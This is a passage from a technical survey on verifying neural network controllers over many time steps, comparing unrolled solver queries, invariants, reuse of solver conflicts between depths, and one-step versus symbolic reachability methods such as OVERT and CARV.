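The two solving times for heavy losses may come from differently trained networks, because the two versions of whiRL gave conflicting results on the other property. The first whiRL found a loop of two states in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate on an excellent connection. whiRL 2.0 proved, with k = 2, that Aurora always eventually raises its rate on such a connection. Both results can't hold for the same network with the same numerical limits, so the network or the limits must have changed between the papers. Amir and colleagues don't explain the difference.

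For Pensieve, whiRL 2.0 needed only k = 1, and the proof took about 20 minutes. That time may cover more than one query. The paper's appendix sets all past download times to the same value and repeats the check for every value from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, which makes 111 cases. If the 20 minutes cover all of them, each took about 11 seconds on average. The proof also assumes that downloads never take longer than 15 seconds.

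### Three small controllers in 2019

In an older comparison, *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) measured how many steps two methods could check in a fixed time. It tested three controllers and gave each method one hour, 16 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. One method ran Reluplex, an early SMT solver for ReLU networks, on unrolled queries. The other was Sotoudeh and Thakur's own method, which computes exactly which states the system can reach.

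| Controller | Steps with Reluplex | Steps with exact regions |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 51 (violation found) |
| Quadcopter | 6 | 25 |
| Satellite | 4 | 13 |

Reluplex stopped 49 steps short of the pendulum violation described in the first section, which the exact method found in about half an hour.

The exact method works because each of these systems has a state with only two components, so the starting states form a region of the plane. A ReLU network divides this region into polygons and is linear on each one. The controlled systems are also linear, so each polygon becomes another polygon one step later. The method therefore never checks combinations of ReLU phases that no state in the region produces. It also carries the polygons forward from one step to the next, whereas Reluplex had to start again with a larger query for each added step.

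When Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, even a single two-dimensional slice of the inputs split into 31,000 to 39,000 polygons, which took 10 to 13 seconds to compute. In a controller that runs repeatedly, each step can split the polygons further. This may be why the method stopped at 25 steps for the quadcopter and 13 for the satellite, though the paper doesn't give the number of polygons at each step. The implementation handles only two-dimensional regions, so it could not analyze the docking spacecraft, whose state has four components, or Aurora, which has 30 inputs.

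Depth doesn't explain the whole gap in the table. To save work, Sotoudeh and Thakur removed starting states that were certain to lead back into the starting set after one step. The remaining states form several separate pieces, so the query has to allow the run to start in any of them. Their method handles such alternatives directly, which they name as one of its advantages over Reluplex. Reluplex might have reached a few more steps if the starting set had been a single connected piece. But the main reason they give for the gap is that their method can use the result of one step in the next.

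### Networks with memory

Aurora receives its recent history as part of its input. Other controllers have an internal memory instead. In a recurrent network, some neurons receive their own previous output as an additional input. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one output, z, which is also its memory:

y₁ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂),  y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁)

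The memory starts at z₀ = 0. To unroll this network for three steps, a verifier makes three copies of the formulas, gives each copy its own x₁ and x₂, and passes z₁ from the first copy to the second and z₂ from the second to the third. The result is an ordinary network with six inputs and nine ReLUs. If the network controls something, each copy also affects the next through the environment, because each action changes the next observation.

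The size of the query depends on how the verifier unrolls the memory. The action at step 5 depends on every observation since step 1. A verifier that traces each action back to the start separately needs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 copies of the recurrent layer for five steps, and 55 for ten. If it instead stores the memory at each step in a variable and reuses it, it needs only five copies for five steps and ten for ten.

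In 2025 Hosseini and colleagues compared three methods on the same recurrent controller. RNSVerify, which Akintunde and colleagues introduced in 2019, unrolls a recurrent network into an equivalent feedforward one. A recursive MILP encoding by Hosseini and Lomuscio describes each step using the variables of the step before. The third method, from the 2025 paper, adds bound propagation to that encoding.

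The controller has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons each and steers a simulated spacecraft, the Lunar Lander, towards a landing pad in unpredictable wind. Each query asks whether the craft's tilt is certain to be below a given angle after exactly t steps. The computer had 16 cores and 256 GB of memory, and the time limit was 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours. These are the times in seconds for the strictest of three angle limits, π/30, or 6 degrees:

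| Steps t | RNSVerify | Recursive MILP | Recursive MILP with propagated bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 195.3 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1,728.7 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 7 | over 10,000 | 147.6 | 100.7 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 9 | over 10,000 | 776.0 | 234.8 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

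RNSVerify's solving time rose 374-fold between the first step and the fifth, an average factor of 4.4 per step. The recursive encoding took less time for ten steps than RNSVerify did for four. All three methods worked on the same controller and property, so much of the growth in RNSVerify's time came from the encoding rather than the problem.

The time in the last column jumps from 0.2 seconds at the third step to 33.3 seconds at the fourth. Bound propagation alone was enough up to the third step. At the fourth, the ranges were too loose, as they were in the halving system, so the MILP solver was needed. For the two less strict angle limits, the jump came one step earlier.

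Propagated bounds still helped after the jump. From the fourth step to the tenth, solving time rose by an average factor of 1.5 per step with them, compared with 1.7 for the recursive encoding alone. In the published times, the bounds made solving 3.5 to 4 times faster at ten steps, depending on the angle limit. This is less than the improvement of around an order of magnitude that Hosseini and colleagues describe at larger depths.

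They also tested groups of two and four agents that must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Solving time grew almost exponentially with the bound t, which they varied from 0 to 9. Their formulas contain one time limit inside another. For example, an agent must reach a landmark within t steps and then stay at one for t more. Raising t by one therefore extends the runs by up to two steps, so solving time grows more slowly per step than per unit of t.

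Another of their experiments kept the depth constant and changed the network. The task was to swing a pendulum upright, and the verifier looked for a run that returns to an earlier state without having succeeded. With one recurrent layer of 10 neurons, a search to depth 20 took 183 seconds. With one layer of 20 neurons, the three searches that went to this depth took between 5,300 and 6,900 seconds, or about 29 to 38 times as long. With two layers of 10, the search was slower still, and three of the four searches ran out of time. The networks were trained separately, though, so they may also behave differently.

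### What the growth means for the horizon

If each step multiplies the solving time by a constant factor r, then ten times as much time buys log 10 / log r additional steps. For the measurements above, this gives:

| Query | Depths compared | Factor per step | Steps gained from ten times the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, heavy losses | 3 to 7 | 2.8 to 17 | 0.8 to 2.2 |
| Pensieve, slow connection | 2 to 8 | about 3 | about 2 |
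| Lunar Lander, RNSVerify | 1 to 5 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Lunar Lander, recursive MILP | 1 to 10 | 1.84 | 3.8 |
| Lunar Lander, with propagated bounds | 4 to 10 | 1.51 | 5.6 |

The researchers do not report these factors and gains, which are calculated from their published times. They show why faster computers extend the horizon only slightly. Ten times as much computing power could have extended RNSVerify's horizon from five steps to six, perhaps seven. Switching to the recursive encoding on the same computer extended it to at least ten.

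Solving time grows only approximately by a constant factor per step. In the recursive MILP column, that factor varies between 1.2 and 2.3. The growth doesn't seem to follow a fixed power of t either, because the factor would then shrink steadily as t increased, but it fell until the sixth step and then rose to 2.3 at the ninth. Extrapolating to 20 or 50 steps from ten data points on one controller would be risky.

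The number of variables grows far more slowly than solving time. Hosseini and colleagues prove that a query for t steps needs at most t + 1 times as many variables as the description of a single step. Between t = 1 and t = 10, this limit rises 5.5-fold, while solving time for the recursive encoding rose 240-fold.

None of these studies reports how many ReLUs remain unstable at each depth, which would be more informative. The Lunar Lander controller has 64 neurons per step, or 640 over ten steps, but bound propagation fixes the phases of some of them. The total also leaves out other sources of case splits. Hosseini and colleagues replace the curved functions that describe the Lunar Lander's motion with straight pieces, and choosing between the pieces takes additional discrete variables. Without counts at each depth, one can't tell how much of the growth in the Lunar Lander solving times came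 from wider ranges and how much from the larger number of possible combinations.

Solving time also depends on the answer, since a search can end at the first violation it finds. On Aurora, whiRL found its two violations at depths 1 and 2 within seconds. If those properties had been true, the search would have had to continue and might have taken longer at the same depths. Queries that end in a violation therefore can't be used to estimate how fast solving time grows for proofs.

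### Replacing the copies with an invariant

A verifier can avoid the growth if it finds an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. Suppose both inputs to the small recurrent network above lie between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is that z never exceeds 2. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 1 for y₁ and a lower limit of 0 for y₂, so each step can add at most 1 to the memory. The computed upper limit on z is therefore 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, which proves the property for two steps but not for three.

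z stays at zero. If x₂ is at least x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = (−x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₁, which can't be positive. If x₂ is smaller, y₁ is zero and y₁ − y₂ = −(x₁ + x₂), which can't be positive either. So if z is zero before a step, it is zero after it. A verifier can prove this with a single query that contains one copy of the network and three ReLUs. The result holds for sequences of any length, whereas an unrolled query would need 300 ReLUs to cover 100 steps.

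RnnVerify, which Jacoby, Barrett and Katz introduced in 2020, applies this idea to recurrent networks. It replaces the memory with an invariant, so query size no longer depends on sequence length. Hosseini and colleagues classify the result as an overapproximation of the network and note that the method addresses networks that read a given sequence, not controllers whose actions change what they observe next.

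Using an invariant gives up completeness, because an invariant can be true but too weak to prove the property. In the small network, "after t steps, z is at most t" is also an invariant, and one copy of the network is enough to prove it. But it allows z to be as high as 3 after three steps, so it can't show that z stays below 2. A verifier that found only this invariant would have to give no answer or report a violation that doesn't exist. A complete solver given the unrolled query for three steps, which contains nine ReLUs, would reach the correct answer without needing an invariant.

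Hosseini and colleagues built a search for invariants into their tool and tested it on controllers that balance a pole on a moving cart. One of its two strategies computes the reachable states step by step until a step produces no new ones. The other starts from all conceivable states and checks whether the states that remain after some number of steps are all safe. For a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons, the tool proved within 12 seconds, and with at most two steps of unrolling, that the pole stays within each of four angle limits forever. For a controller with one layer of 32 neurons, it proved the strictest limit in 41 seconds but ran out of time on two of the looser ones. Those two properties were also true, because a pole that stays within the strictest limit stays within the looser ones, so the search can evidently fail to finish in time even when the property holds.

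whiRL 2.0 looks for simpler invariants that involve only one decision at a time. For heavy losses, the user chooses an upper limit on the sending ratio, and the tool looks for the lowest value above which Aurora always reduces its rate. It runs a binary search, in which each query contains one copy of the network and halves the interval that remains. Amir and colleagues report that this takes a few seconds. As long as all recent sending ratios stay within the range it finds, every single decision lowers the rate, so there is no need to examine five consecutive states. The 4.5-hour proof covers every sending ratio from 2 upwards, including ratios at which an individual decision may be wrong and only a later one corrects it.

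## What can a solver reuse when one more step is added?

A verifier that raises the depth one step at a time repeats much of its work. The query for k + 1 steps contains every network copy and transition in the query for k steps, but Elsaleh and colleagues point out that neural network verifiers typically discard their earlier results and start again. Separate queries for depths 1 to 10 contain 55 copies of the network in total, 45 of which repeat copies from earlier queries. In the Lunar Lander experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, the ten-step query with propagated bounds took 396 seconds, and the nine shorter queries took 686 seconds in total.

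### Learned clauses in hardware verification

Engineers who verify computer chips faced the same problem in the early 2000s. A chip's state consists of bits, so its k-step query is a purely logical formula. A SAT solver looks for true and false values that satisfy it. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several bits to have a particular value. Whenever a partial assignment leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the choices that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. For example, if x = true, y = false and z = false can't occur together, the new clause requires that x is false, y is true or z is true. These learned clauses correspond to the conflicts of a neural network verifier.

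Shtrichman, in *Pruning Techniques for the SAT-Based Bounded Model Checking Problem* (2001), worked out which learned clauses remain valid when the unrolling depth k increases. The formula describes the initial state and the transitions, and includes a clause requiring at least one state to be bad. Adding a step adds one transition and changes only the bad-state clause, which must now cover the new state. The solver can therefore keep any learned clause it derived without using the bad-state clause.

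Shtrichman's solver tracks this by marking clauses. It first marks every clause except the one about bad states, then marks each new clause it learns if all the clauses that led to the contradiction are marked. Only marked clauses pass to the next query. Solving the formula without the clause about bad states would also yield reusable clauses, but very few, because the chip has plenty of ordinary runs and the solver finds one almost immediately.

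The solver can also reuse learned clauses at other time steps. The transitions are the same at every step except for the numbering, so anything the solver derives from the transitions between steps 1 and 3 also holds between steps 2 and 4. Shtrichman's second technique copies such clauses to every position where they fit. It can't copy a clause that depends on the initial-state constraint, because only the first state has to satisfy that constraint.

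Shtrichman tested both techniques on 15 chip designs from IBM. Six became at least 50 percent faster to verify, seven were so easy that reuse made little difference, and two exceeded the time limit with every method. For one design that had no violation at any tested depth, the times in seconds were:

| Depth k | No reuse | Learned clauses kept | Kept and copied in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
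| 15 | 91 | 58 | 48 |
| 16 | 192 | 155 | 214 |
| 17 | over 20,000 | about 16,000 | 6,211 |
| 18 | over 20,000 | over 20,000 | over 20,000 |

Reuse extended the horizon by one step. Even with both techniques, the solving time rose 29-fold between k = 16 and k = 17.

*Temporal Induction by Incremental SAT Solving* (Een and Sörensson, 2003) shows how to keep every learned clause without tracking where it came from. The solver assumes "state k is bad" for a single search instead of adding it as a clause. During the search, it treats the assumption like one of its own choices, and the clauses it learns are true regardless of those choices. A clause that depended on the assumption therefore takes the form "if state k is bad, then …", which remains true at every depth. Once the search has shown that state k can't be bad, the solver adds this as a permanent fact and moves on to the next transition.

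*Effective SAT Solving*, Sörensson's thesis, reprints the paper with its measurements. A bounded check of one benchmark to depth 97 took 10.7 seconds with reuse and 141.8 seconds without. A check of another to depth 28 took 52 seconds with reuse and 278 without. Some of this gain comes from the solver not rereading nearly the same formula at each depth. Benchmarks that needed few steps gained little: one induction proof of length 4 took 12.2 seconds with reuse and 13.5 without.

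Users could also skip the shallow queries and run a single deep one. Een and Sörensson compared the two approaches on nine systems with known violations. The single query was usually at least as fast as the step-by-step search when its depth exactly matched the shortest violation. When it was 25 percent too deep, the step-by-step search was faster on five of the nine systems.

### Conflict reuse in Marabou

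A SAT solver can treat the phase of each ReLU in a network as a bit, but it needs another program to determine which combinations of phases are arithmetically possible. Elsaleh and colleagues connected the SAT solver CaDiCaL to Marabou for this purpose. When Marabou's bounds show that a branch of the search contains no violation, Marabou stores the phases fixed on that branch as a conflict. For a later query, CaDiCaL can load the conflicts from selected earlier queries as clauses.

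At each node of the new search, Marabou first propagates bounds as usual. If the bounds don't settle the case, it passes the phases fixed so far to CaDiCaL, which checks them against the inherited conflicts. Suppose one conflict consists of ReLU 1 active, ReLU 2 inactive and ReLU 3 active. If all three phases are fixed this way, Marabou discards the branch. If only the first two are, ReLU 3 must be inactive, and Marabou adds this to its bounds. If CaDiCaL finds neither a conflict nor an implied phase, Marabou splits on another ReLU.

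Elsaleh and colleagues prove that inheriting conflicts from an earlier query is sound if the later query refines it, meaning that both concern the same network and the later query allows no inputs or outputs that the earlier one excluded. Any violation in the later query would also be a violation in the earlier one, with the same phases, so a combination of phases that the earlier query ruled out cannot produce a violation in the later one. Conflicts can therefore pass from a looser query to a stricter one, but not generally in the other direction.

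In the first of three test tasks, Marabou looked for the largest change to an image of a handwritten digit that cannot alter its classification. It ran a binary search over limits on the size of the change, and each query reused conflicts found in queries with larger limits. Reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speedup, and raised the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

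The second task had the largest speedup, a factor of 1.92, with the average time falling from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. Its 491 queries came from training a safety certificate for the docking spacecraft. If a query timed out, Marabou split its input range in half, and both halves inherited the conflicts found so far. On average, Marabou recorded only 7.9 conflicts per task and used inherited ones 1.7 times, but a single conflict can save a lot of time if it removes a large part of the search tree by applying near the root.

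The third task was to find a small set of pixels that is enough to determine how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that Marabou could reuse. For these images, reuse reduced the average set from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels. In the first 20 seconds, the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead, because recording conflicts takes time.

None of these tasks unrolls a controller over several steps, so the speedups don't show how much conflict reuse would extend a provable horizon. The theorem doesn't apply directly either, because going from k to k + 1 copies makes the network in the query larger.

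### Which conflicts survive another step

The following argument, which is not from a published study, adapts the theorem to unrolled queries. If we add a spare copy of the network to the k-step query and leave its input unconstrained, the copy doesn't rule out any run of the first k states, because a network returns some output for any input. The answer and the conflicts therefore stay the same, and the k-step query now contains k + 1 copies, as many as the (k + 1)-step query.

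The deeper query keeps the initial set and the existing transitions and adds a transition into a new last state, which makes it stricter. But it also loosens the condition on bad states from "one of the first k states is bad" to "one of the first k + 1 states is bad", so it doesn't refine the earlier query as a whole. The solver can reuse conflicts that follow from the initial set and the transitions alone, but conflicts that relied on the condition about bad states may no longer be valid.

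Reusing a conflict can give a wrong result, as the halving system shows. In the earlier five-copy query, the solver could close the branch in which the first ReLU of copy 5 is active, because that case satisfies the property, and record "first ReLU of copy 5 active" as a conflict. But that ReLU is active in every real run, so a six-copy query that reused the conflict would exclude all real runs and return UNSAT even if the property failed at the next step. By contrast, the initial set and the first two transitions imply that x₃ is at least 0.25, so "first ReLU of copy 3 inactive" is a valid conflict at any depth.

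If the k-step query was UNSAT, the solver can add as a fact that the first k states are safe, as Een and Sörensson do, and check only state k + 1. It then no longer needs the conflicts that relied on the condition about bad states. The solver can reuse the conflicts it derived without that condition, but there may be few of them, since a verifier closes a branch as soon as its bounds exclude a violation, often long before the combination of phases becomes impossible.

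The verifier also has to identify which conflicts are safe to keep. The stored list of phases doesn't show this, but the verifier could recheck each closed branch without the condition about bad states, which takes an extra bound computation per branch. It could also use Marabou's proof certificates. According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou can output, for each closed branch, a combination of linear constraints that contradicts the variables' bounds. The conflict is safe to keep if the condition about bad states has zero weight in this combination and none of the bounds depend on that condition.

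Some queries impose the same condition on every state. To prove that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under heavy losses, whiRL 2.0 searched for k consecutive states in which it doesn't. Another step adds one more state with the same condition and removes nothing, so all conflicts carry over. The window may also begin anywhere in a run, so states 2 to k + 1 satisfy the same constraints as states 1 to k, and every conflict holds one copy later as well. A conflict between copies 1 and 2 yields four conflicts in a five-copy query. (A verifier would only raise k after finding such a window or running out of time.)

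The first whiRL's search for loops doesn't have this advantage. The last state of a loop has to lead back to an earlier one, and this condition moves to the new last state whenever k increases, so the solver can't reuse conflicts that depend on it.

In k-induction, what a solver can reuse depends on which end of the sequence the new state is added to. The induction step looks for k safe states followed by a bad one. If a verifier adds the new state at the end, the bad state moves and some learned clauses become invalid. Een and Sörensson add it at the front, so the bad state stays in place, the new query only adds constraints, and every learned clause remains valid. The same reasoning applies to conflicts between ReLU phases if the verifier numbers the network copies from the end.

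Even when a query has an initial set, a solver can still reuse some conflicts at other time steps if they follow from the transitions alone. For example, when the halving system starts in [−1, 1], its state never changes sign. This gives two conflicts between the first ReLUs of copies 1 and 2, which Shtrichman's technique would copy to each of the nine neighbouring pairs in a ten-copy query. These 18 conflicts leave only two of the 1,024 combinations for those ten ReLUs.

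### Reusing bounds and regions

Numerical bounds follow the same rule. The ranges for copies 1 to k that come from the initial set and the transitions hold at every greater depth, so a verifier that stores them only has to compute ranges for the new copy. This saves the most time when the verifier tightens ranges by solving optimization problems. In the halving system, it would have to tighten the third copy's range only once to keep both of that copy's ReLUs stable at all later depths. Reusing a loose range also saves time but does not tighten it.

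The solver needs to recompute other bounds. Some methods narrow the ranges by working backwards from the target violation, and these ranges become invalid when the condition on bad states changes. Bounds computed inside a branch hold only for the phases fixed in that branch. The verifier still has to trace a symbolic bound for the new copy back through all k earlier copies, even if it stores all its results for them.

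If a query has no initial set and imposes the same condition on every state, the verifier can also reuse the ranges stored for one copy on the next copy. The values in copy 3 of the longer window must then lie within the stored ranges of both copy 2 and copy 3, so the verifier can use the overlap.

Wu and colleagues explain that Marabou's linear programming engine stores its equations in a table, and that adding an equation means recomputing the table from scratch. Marabou 2.0 therefore represents case splits as changes to bounds, which reduced the engine's running time by more than half. Adding a copy of the network adds equations, so the engine would have to rebuild its table at each depth. Including spare copies from the start would avoid the rebuilding but make the shallow queries larger.

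Sotoudeh and Thakur's method in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* allows more complete reuse. Its list of polygons and linear functions describes the network rather than a particular depth, so it is valid at every step as long as the states stay within the area it covers. The list can also be short. In one of their examples, a network with three inputs and four ReLUs divides a flat square of inputs into only six regions, although four ReLUs have 16 combinations of phases.

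A solver can avoid a lot of work by carrying forward only the reached states. The tent map sends each half of [0, 1] onto the whole interval, so a tool that merges overlapping regions would have a single region after every step, while the number of patterns in the unrolled query doubles with each step.

### Reusing the search tree

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse the order in which a verifier split the problem. Their tool, IVAN, is for networks whose weights have changed slightly, for example through rounding to make the network faster. IVAN saves the tree of splits from the original proof and starts the new search at the tree's leaves. It recomputes the bounds at each leaf and splits further where they are too loose. Reusing the old tree can't make the new proof unsound, because the leaves together cover every case whatever the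 weights are.

In a small example, a proof from scratch needs bounds for nine nodes, while one that starts from the old leaves needs five. A binary tree has one more leaf than it has inner nodes, so skipping the inner nodes saves at most slightly less than half of the bound computations. IVAN saves more by removing splits that barely improved the bounds the first time, which reduces the example to three nodes. The average speedup was 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Elsaleh and colleagues cite later work on modified networks by Tang (2024) and by Zhang and colleagues (2025).

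The spare copy would again meet IVAN's requirement that both networks have the same architecture, but the old splits may be in the wrong place. With five copies of the halving system, one split in copy 5 completed the proof. With six copies and the original ranges, the active case of that split still permits a final state of −0.95, so the solver has to split again. Moving the split to copy 6 completes the proof immediately. For unrolled queries, shifting the split tree by one copy may therefore be better than reusing it unchanged.

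In *Reusing Search Tree for Incremental SAT Solving of Temporal Induction*, Yin, He and colleagues kept both the search tree and the learned clauses from one induction query to the next when verifying chip designs.

### The new cases in an added copy

Reuse can stop the growth in solving time if each ReLU in the new copy has only one possible phase. Suppose a solver has already shown that the first ReLU is active and the second inactive in each of the first k copies of the halving system. Those copies are then linear, so the solver can determine the phases in copy k + 1 with a small linear program. It can handle each further step the same way, without searching.

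In the tent map, by contrast, all 1,024 patterns after ten steps occur in real runs, so no valid conflict derived from the initial set and the transitions can exclude any of them. The eleventh copy doubles the number of patterns. Stored bounds may still prove a simple property, such as that the state never exceeds 1, but if a property depends on the individual patterns, the solver has to examine cases that did not exist in the previous query.

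A simple model shows how much reuse could save between these extremes. Suppose each query repeats all the work of the previous one before adding its own, and reuse removes exactly the repeated part. Checking every depth up to k then takes as long as the last query alone would take without reuse. For the Lunar Lander times, this would make the whole series 2.7 times as fast with propagated bounds, where each step multiplied the time by about 1.5, but only 1.3 times as fast with RNSVerify, where the factor was 4.4. The new work would still grow by the same factor at every step. Actual savings could be larger, because old conflicts can also close new branches, or smaller, because many conflicts become invalid.

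Reuse would extend the horizon only slightly. The best speedup that Elsaleh and colleagues measured was a factor of 1.92. If it also applied to unrolled queries, it would add about one and a half steps when each step multiplies the solving time by 1.5, and less than half a step when each step multiplies it by 4.4.

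## What is gained and lost by abstracting each step?

Reusing earlier results reduces the computation a deep query needs, but the query still contains a copy of the network for every step. Concrete reachability avoids deep queries by handling one copy at a time and starting each step from a simple set, such as a box, that encloses the states reached so far. This makes verification incomplete.

### One step at a time

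Concrete reachability starts from a box X₀ that contains every allowed initial state. It then repeats the same calculation on the latest box, Xₜ:

1. For each state variable, calculate a lower and an upper bound on its next value, valid for every state in Xₜ.
2. Take these bounds as the sides of the next box, Xₜ₊₁.
3. Check whether Xₜ₊₁ overlaps the bad states. If it does, stop without a proof.
4. Forget Xₜ and continue from Xₜ₊₁.

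Each box contains every state the system can reach at that step, so if no box overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe over the whole horizon.

How tight the boxes are depends on how the verifier calculates the bounds. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the state. A verifier could use these functions only to find the range of possible actions, then combine every action in that range with every state in the box. Everett and colleagues point out that this is needlessly loose, since a controller doesn't apply both extreme actions in the same state. They keep the linear functions instead, so the bound on the next state accounts for how the action depends on the current state. In the halving system, this would give the exact range at every step.

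Each step needs two bounds per state variable and one copy of the network. If the verifier spends the same effort on every step, 50 steps take about 50 times as long as one. (An exact solver may need more time for later steps, because wider boxes can leave more ReLUs undecided.)

Errors can build up even if every bound is exact. Consider another invented system, with two state variables and a controller whose ReLUs never change phase, so that the whole loop is linear:

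a′ = (a + b)/2,  b′ = (b − a)/2

Each step rotates the state 45 degrees around the origin and divides its distance from the origin by √2. Suppose a and b both start between −1 and 1. After one step, the true set is a smaller square with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The smallest box around it again runs from −1 to 1 in both directions and has twice the area of the true set. Every later step starts from this box and produces it again. Meanwhile, the true set shrinks to the square between −½ and ½ after two steps and to the square between −1/32 and 1/32 after ten. By then the computed box has 1,024 times the area of the true set. This excess, the wrapping error, comes from discarding the relation between a and b, so better bounds on a single step can't remove it.

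### Several steps at once

Symbolic reachability keeps that relation. The verifier substitutes the formulas for the first step into those for the second and gets a″ = b/2 and b″ = −a/2. Both therefore lie between −½ and ½, and these bounds are exact.

With a network in the loop, the verifier usually can't write the result as a short formula. *Polyhedral Enclosures* instead unrolls several steps into one optimization problem. The solver searches for the lowest and highest value of each state variable after the last step, so it builds only one box.

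In a 2023 paper, Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab call this one-shot analysis, in contrast to recursive analysis, which builds a box after every step. Rober and How used it as a baseline for a wheeled robot that has to pass two obstacles within 52 steps. Their computer used up its 32 GB of memory after 390 seconds, having completed the boxes for the first 40 steps. Those 40 boxes required analyzing 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 copies of the loop.

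### OVERT's straight segments

A MILP can't represent the nonlinear dynamics of many physical systems. A car's next position, for example, depends on its speed times the cosine of its heading. OVERT (Sidrane, Maleki, Irfan and Kochenderfer, 2022) bounds such functions above and below with chains of straight segments.

OVERT first rewrites the equations of motion so that every curved function in them has only one variable. For instance, the product xy equals ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², which contains only sums and squares. (OVERT may use a different identity.) It then bounds each one-variable function separately. Where the function curves upwards, chords between points on the curve give an upper bound and tangents give a lower bound. The reverse holds where it curves downwards. OVERT places the points to minimise the area between the segments and the curve.

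A single chord from (0, 0) to (2, 4) overestimates x² by up to 1 between 0 and 2. Two chords that meet at (1, 1) overestimate it by at most ¼. Halving the length of the segments cuts the largest error to a quarter of its size, but the solver then has more segments to choose between.

The resulting MILP combines the segments with the exact ReLU encoding by Tjeng and colleagues, so only the segments and the boxes introduce error.

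OVERT combines concrete and symbolic queries. It calculates several boxes one step at a time, then calculates the next box with a single symbolic query that goes back to the last tight box. The one-step boxes are used to check the steps in between, and their wrapping error doesn't carry over because the symbolic query doesn't use them.

Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, compared this scheme with purely concrete reachability on a simulated car whose controller has 100 neurons. They divided the total volume of the computed boxes by the volume of the tightest boxes around a million simulated runs. One-step queries took 10.3 seconds and gave a ratio of 37.7, while the hybrid scheme took 400 seconds and gave a ratio of 4.9. Volume exaggerates the difference, since doubling every side of a four-dimensional box multiplies its volume by 16. The ratios of summed widths were 1.88 and 1.31. Whether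 that improvement is worth 39 times the computing time depends on how close the bad states are.

### Choosing when to be symbolic

OVERT set the lengths of its symbolic queries by hand, using data from earlier runs. Sidrane and Tumova replaced this with an algorithm that takes a time budget. It starts with a search phase, computing symbolic boxes from the initial set at depths 1, 2, 3 and so on. After each query, it records the time per step and keeps the largest value so far, t. After the query at depth m, the next one should take about (m + 1)·t, and the remaining n − m − 1 steps of the horizon about (n − m − 1)·t. The sum is n·t, so the search continues while n·t is less than the time left.

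When the search ends, the algorithm covers the rest of the horizon in symbolic jumps of roughly equal length. If the horizon is 25 steps and the search reached depth 8, 17 steps remain. Two jumps of 8 would leave a single step at the end and a loose final box, so the algorithm makes jumps of 6, 6 and 5. The search phase also produces tight boxes for the first steps, which matters because errors from those steps have the most time to grow.

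On the car with 100 neurons, the algorithm took 117 seconds instead of 400 and reduced the volume ratio from 4.9 to 3.9. On a car with 200 neurons, it took 131 seconds instead of 378, again with smaller boxes. The gains were smaller on a pendulum, where it was 21 percent faster, and on TORA, a cart with a rotating weight, where it was 24 percent faster with about the same error. The rule assumes that a query's time grows in proportion to its depth, but Sidrane and Tumova acknowledge that the growth can be exponential, so the algorithm can exceed its budget. It stops a query that runs too long only after the solver has found a usable bound.

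A larger budget does not guarantee tighter boxes. In the rotating system, a two-step query halves the width of the box because the true set is upright again when the query ends. A three-step query also only halves it, because the true set then stands on a corner. After 12 steps, a chain of two-step queries gives the box between −1/64 and 1/64, while a chain of three-step queries gives the wider box between −1/16 and 1/16, even though each of its queries contains more copies.

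Neither schedule depends on the property. A loose box does no harm if no bad states are near, and Rober and How built their method, constraint-aware refinement (CARV), on this observation. CARV takes concrete steps until a box overlaps the bad states. It then searches back at most k_max steps for a box it has already tightened and recalculates the overlapping box symbolically from there. If the overlap remains, CARV goes back to the initial set and recalculates a chain of boxes at intervals of k_max steps. It gives up if the last box still overlaps.

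The tests of CARV used the robot and a double integrator, a simple model of an object whose acceleration the network controls. The fixed schedule in the table used symbolic queries at regular intervals, every ten steps for the robot.

| Method | Double integrator, 30 steps | Robot, 52 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic throughout | 29.4 s, proved | out of memory |
| Symbolic at fixed intervals | 1.8 s, not proved | 9.7 s, not proved |
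| CARV | 3.1 s, proved | 9.3 s, proved |

For the robot, CARV needed only concrete steps until step 35, when a box first touched the second obstacle. All three methods calculated their bounds with CROWN rather than MILPs. CROWN encloses one or more steps of the loop between linear functions. The middle row therefore gives results for a schedule like OVERT's, not for OVERT itself.

The fixed schedule was also sensitive to the choice of interval. Rober and How tried values from 6 to 24 for the robot. Both methods failed at 6 and 7, and both succeeded at 8. At every larger value they tried, only CARV succeeded. They also enlarged the obstacles, whose radii were originally 2.2 and 1.6. The fixed schedule failed even at its best interval when the radii grew by 0.002. CARV still found a proof when they grew by 0.20 with k_max = 10, and by 0.29 with k_max = 24.

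### Working back from the obstacle

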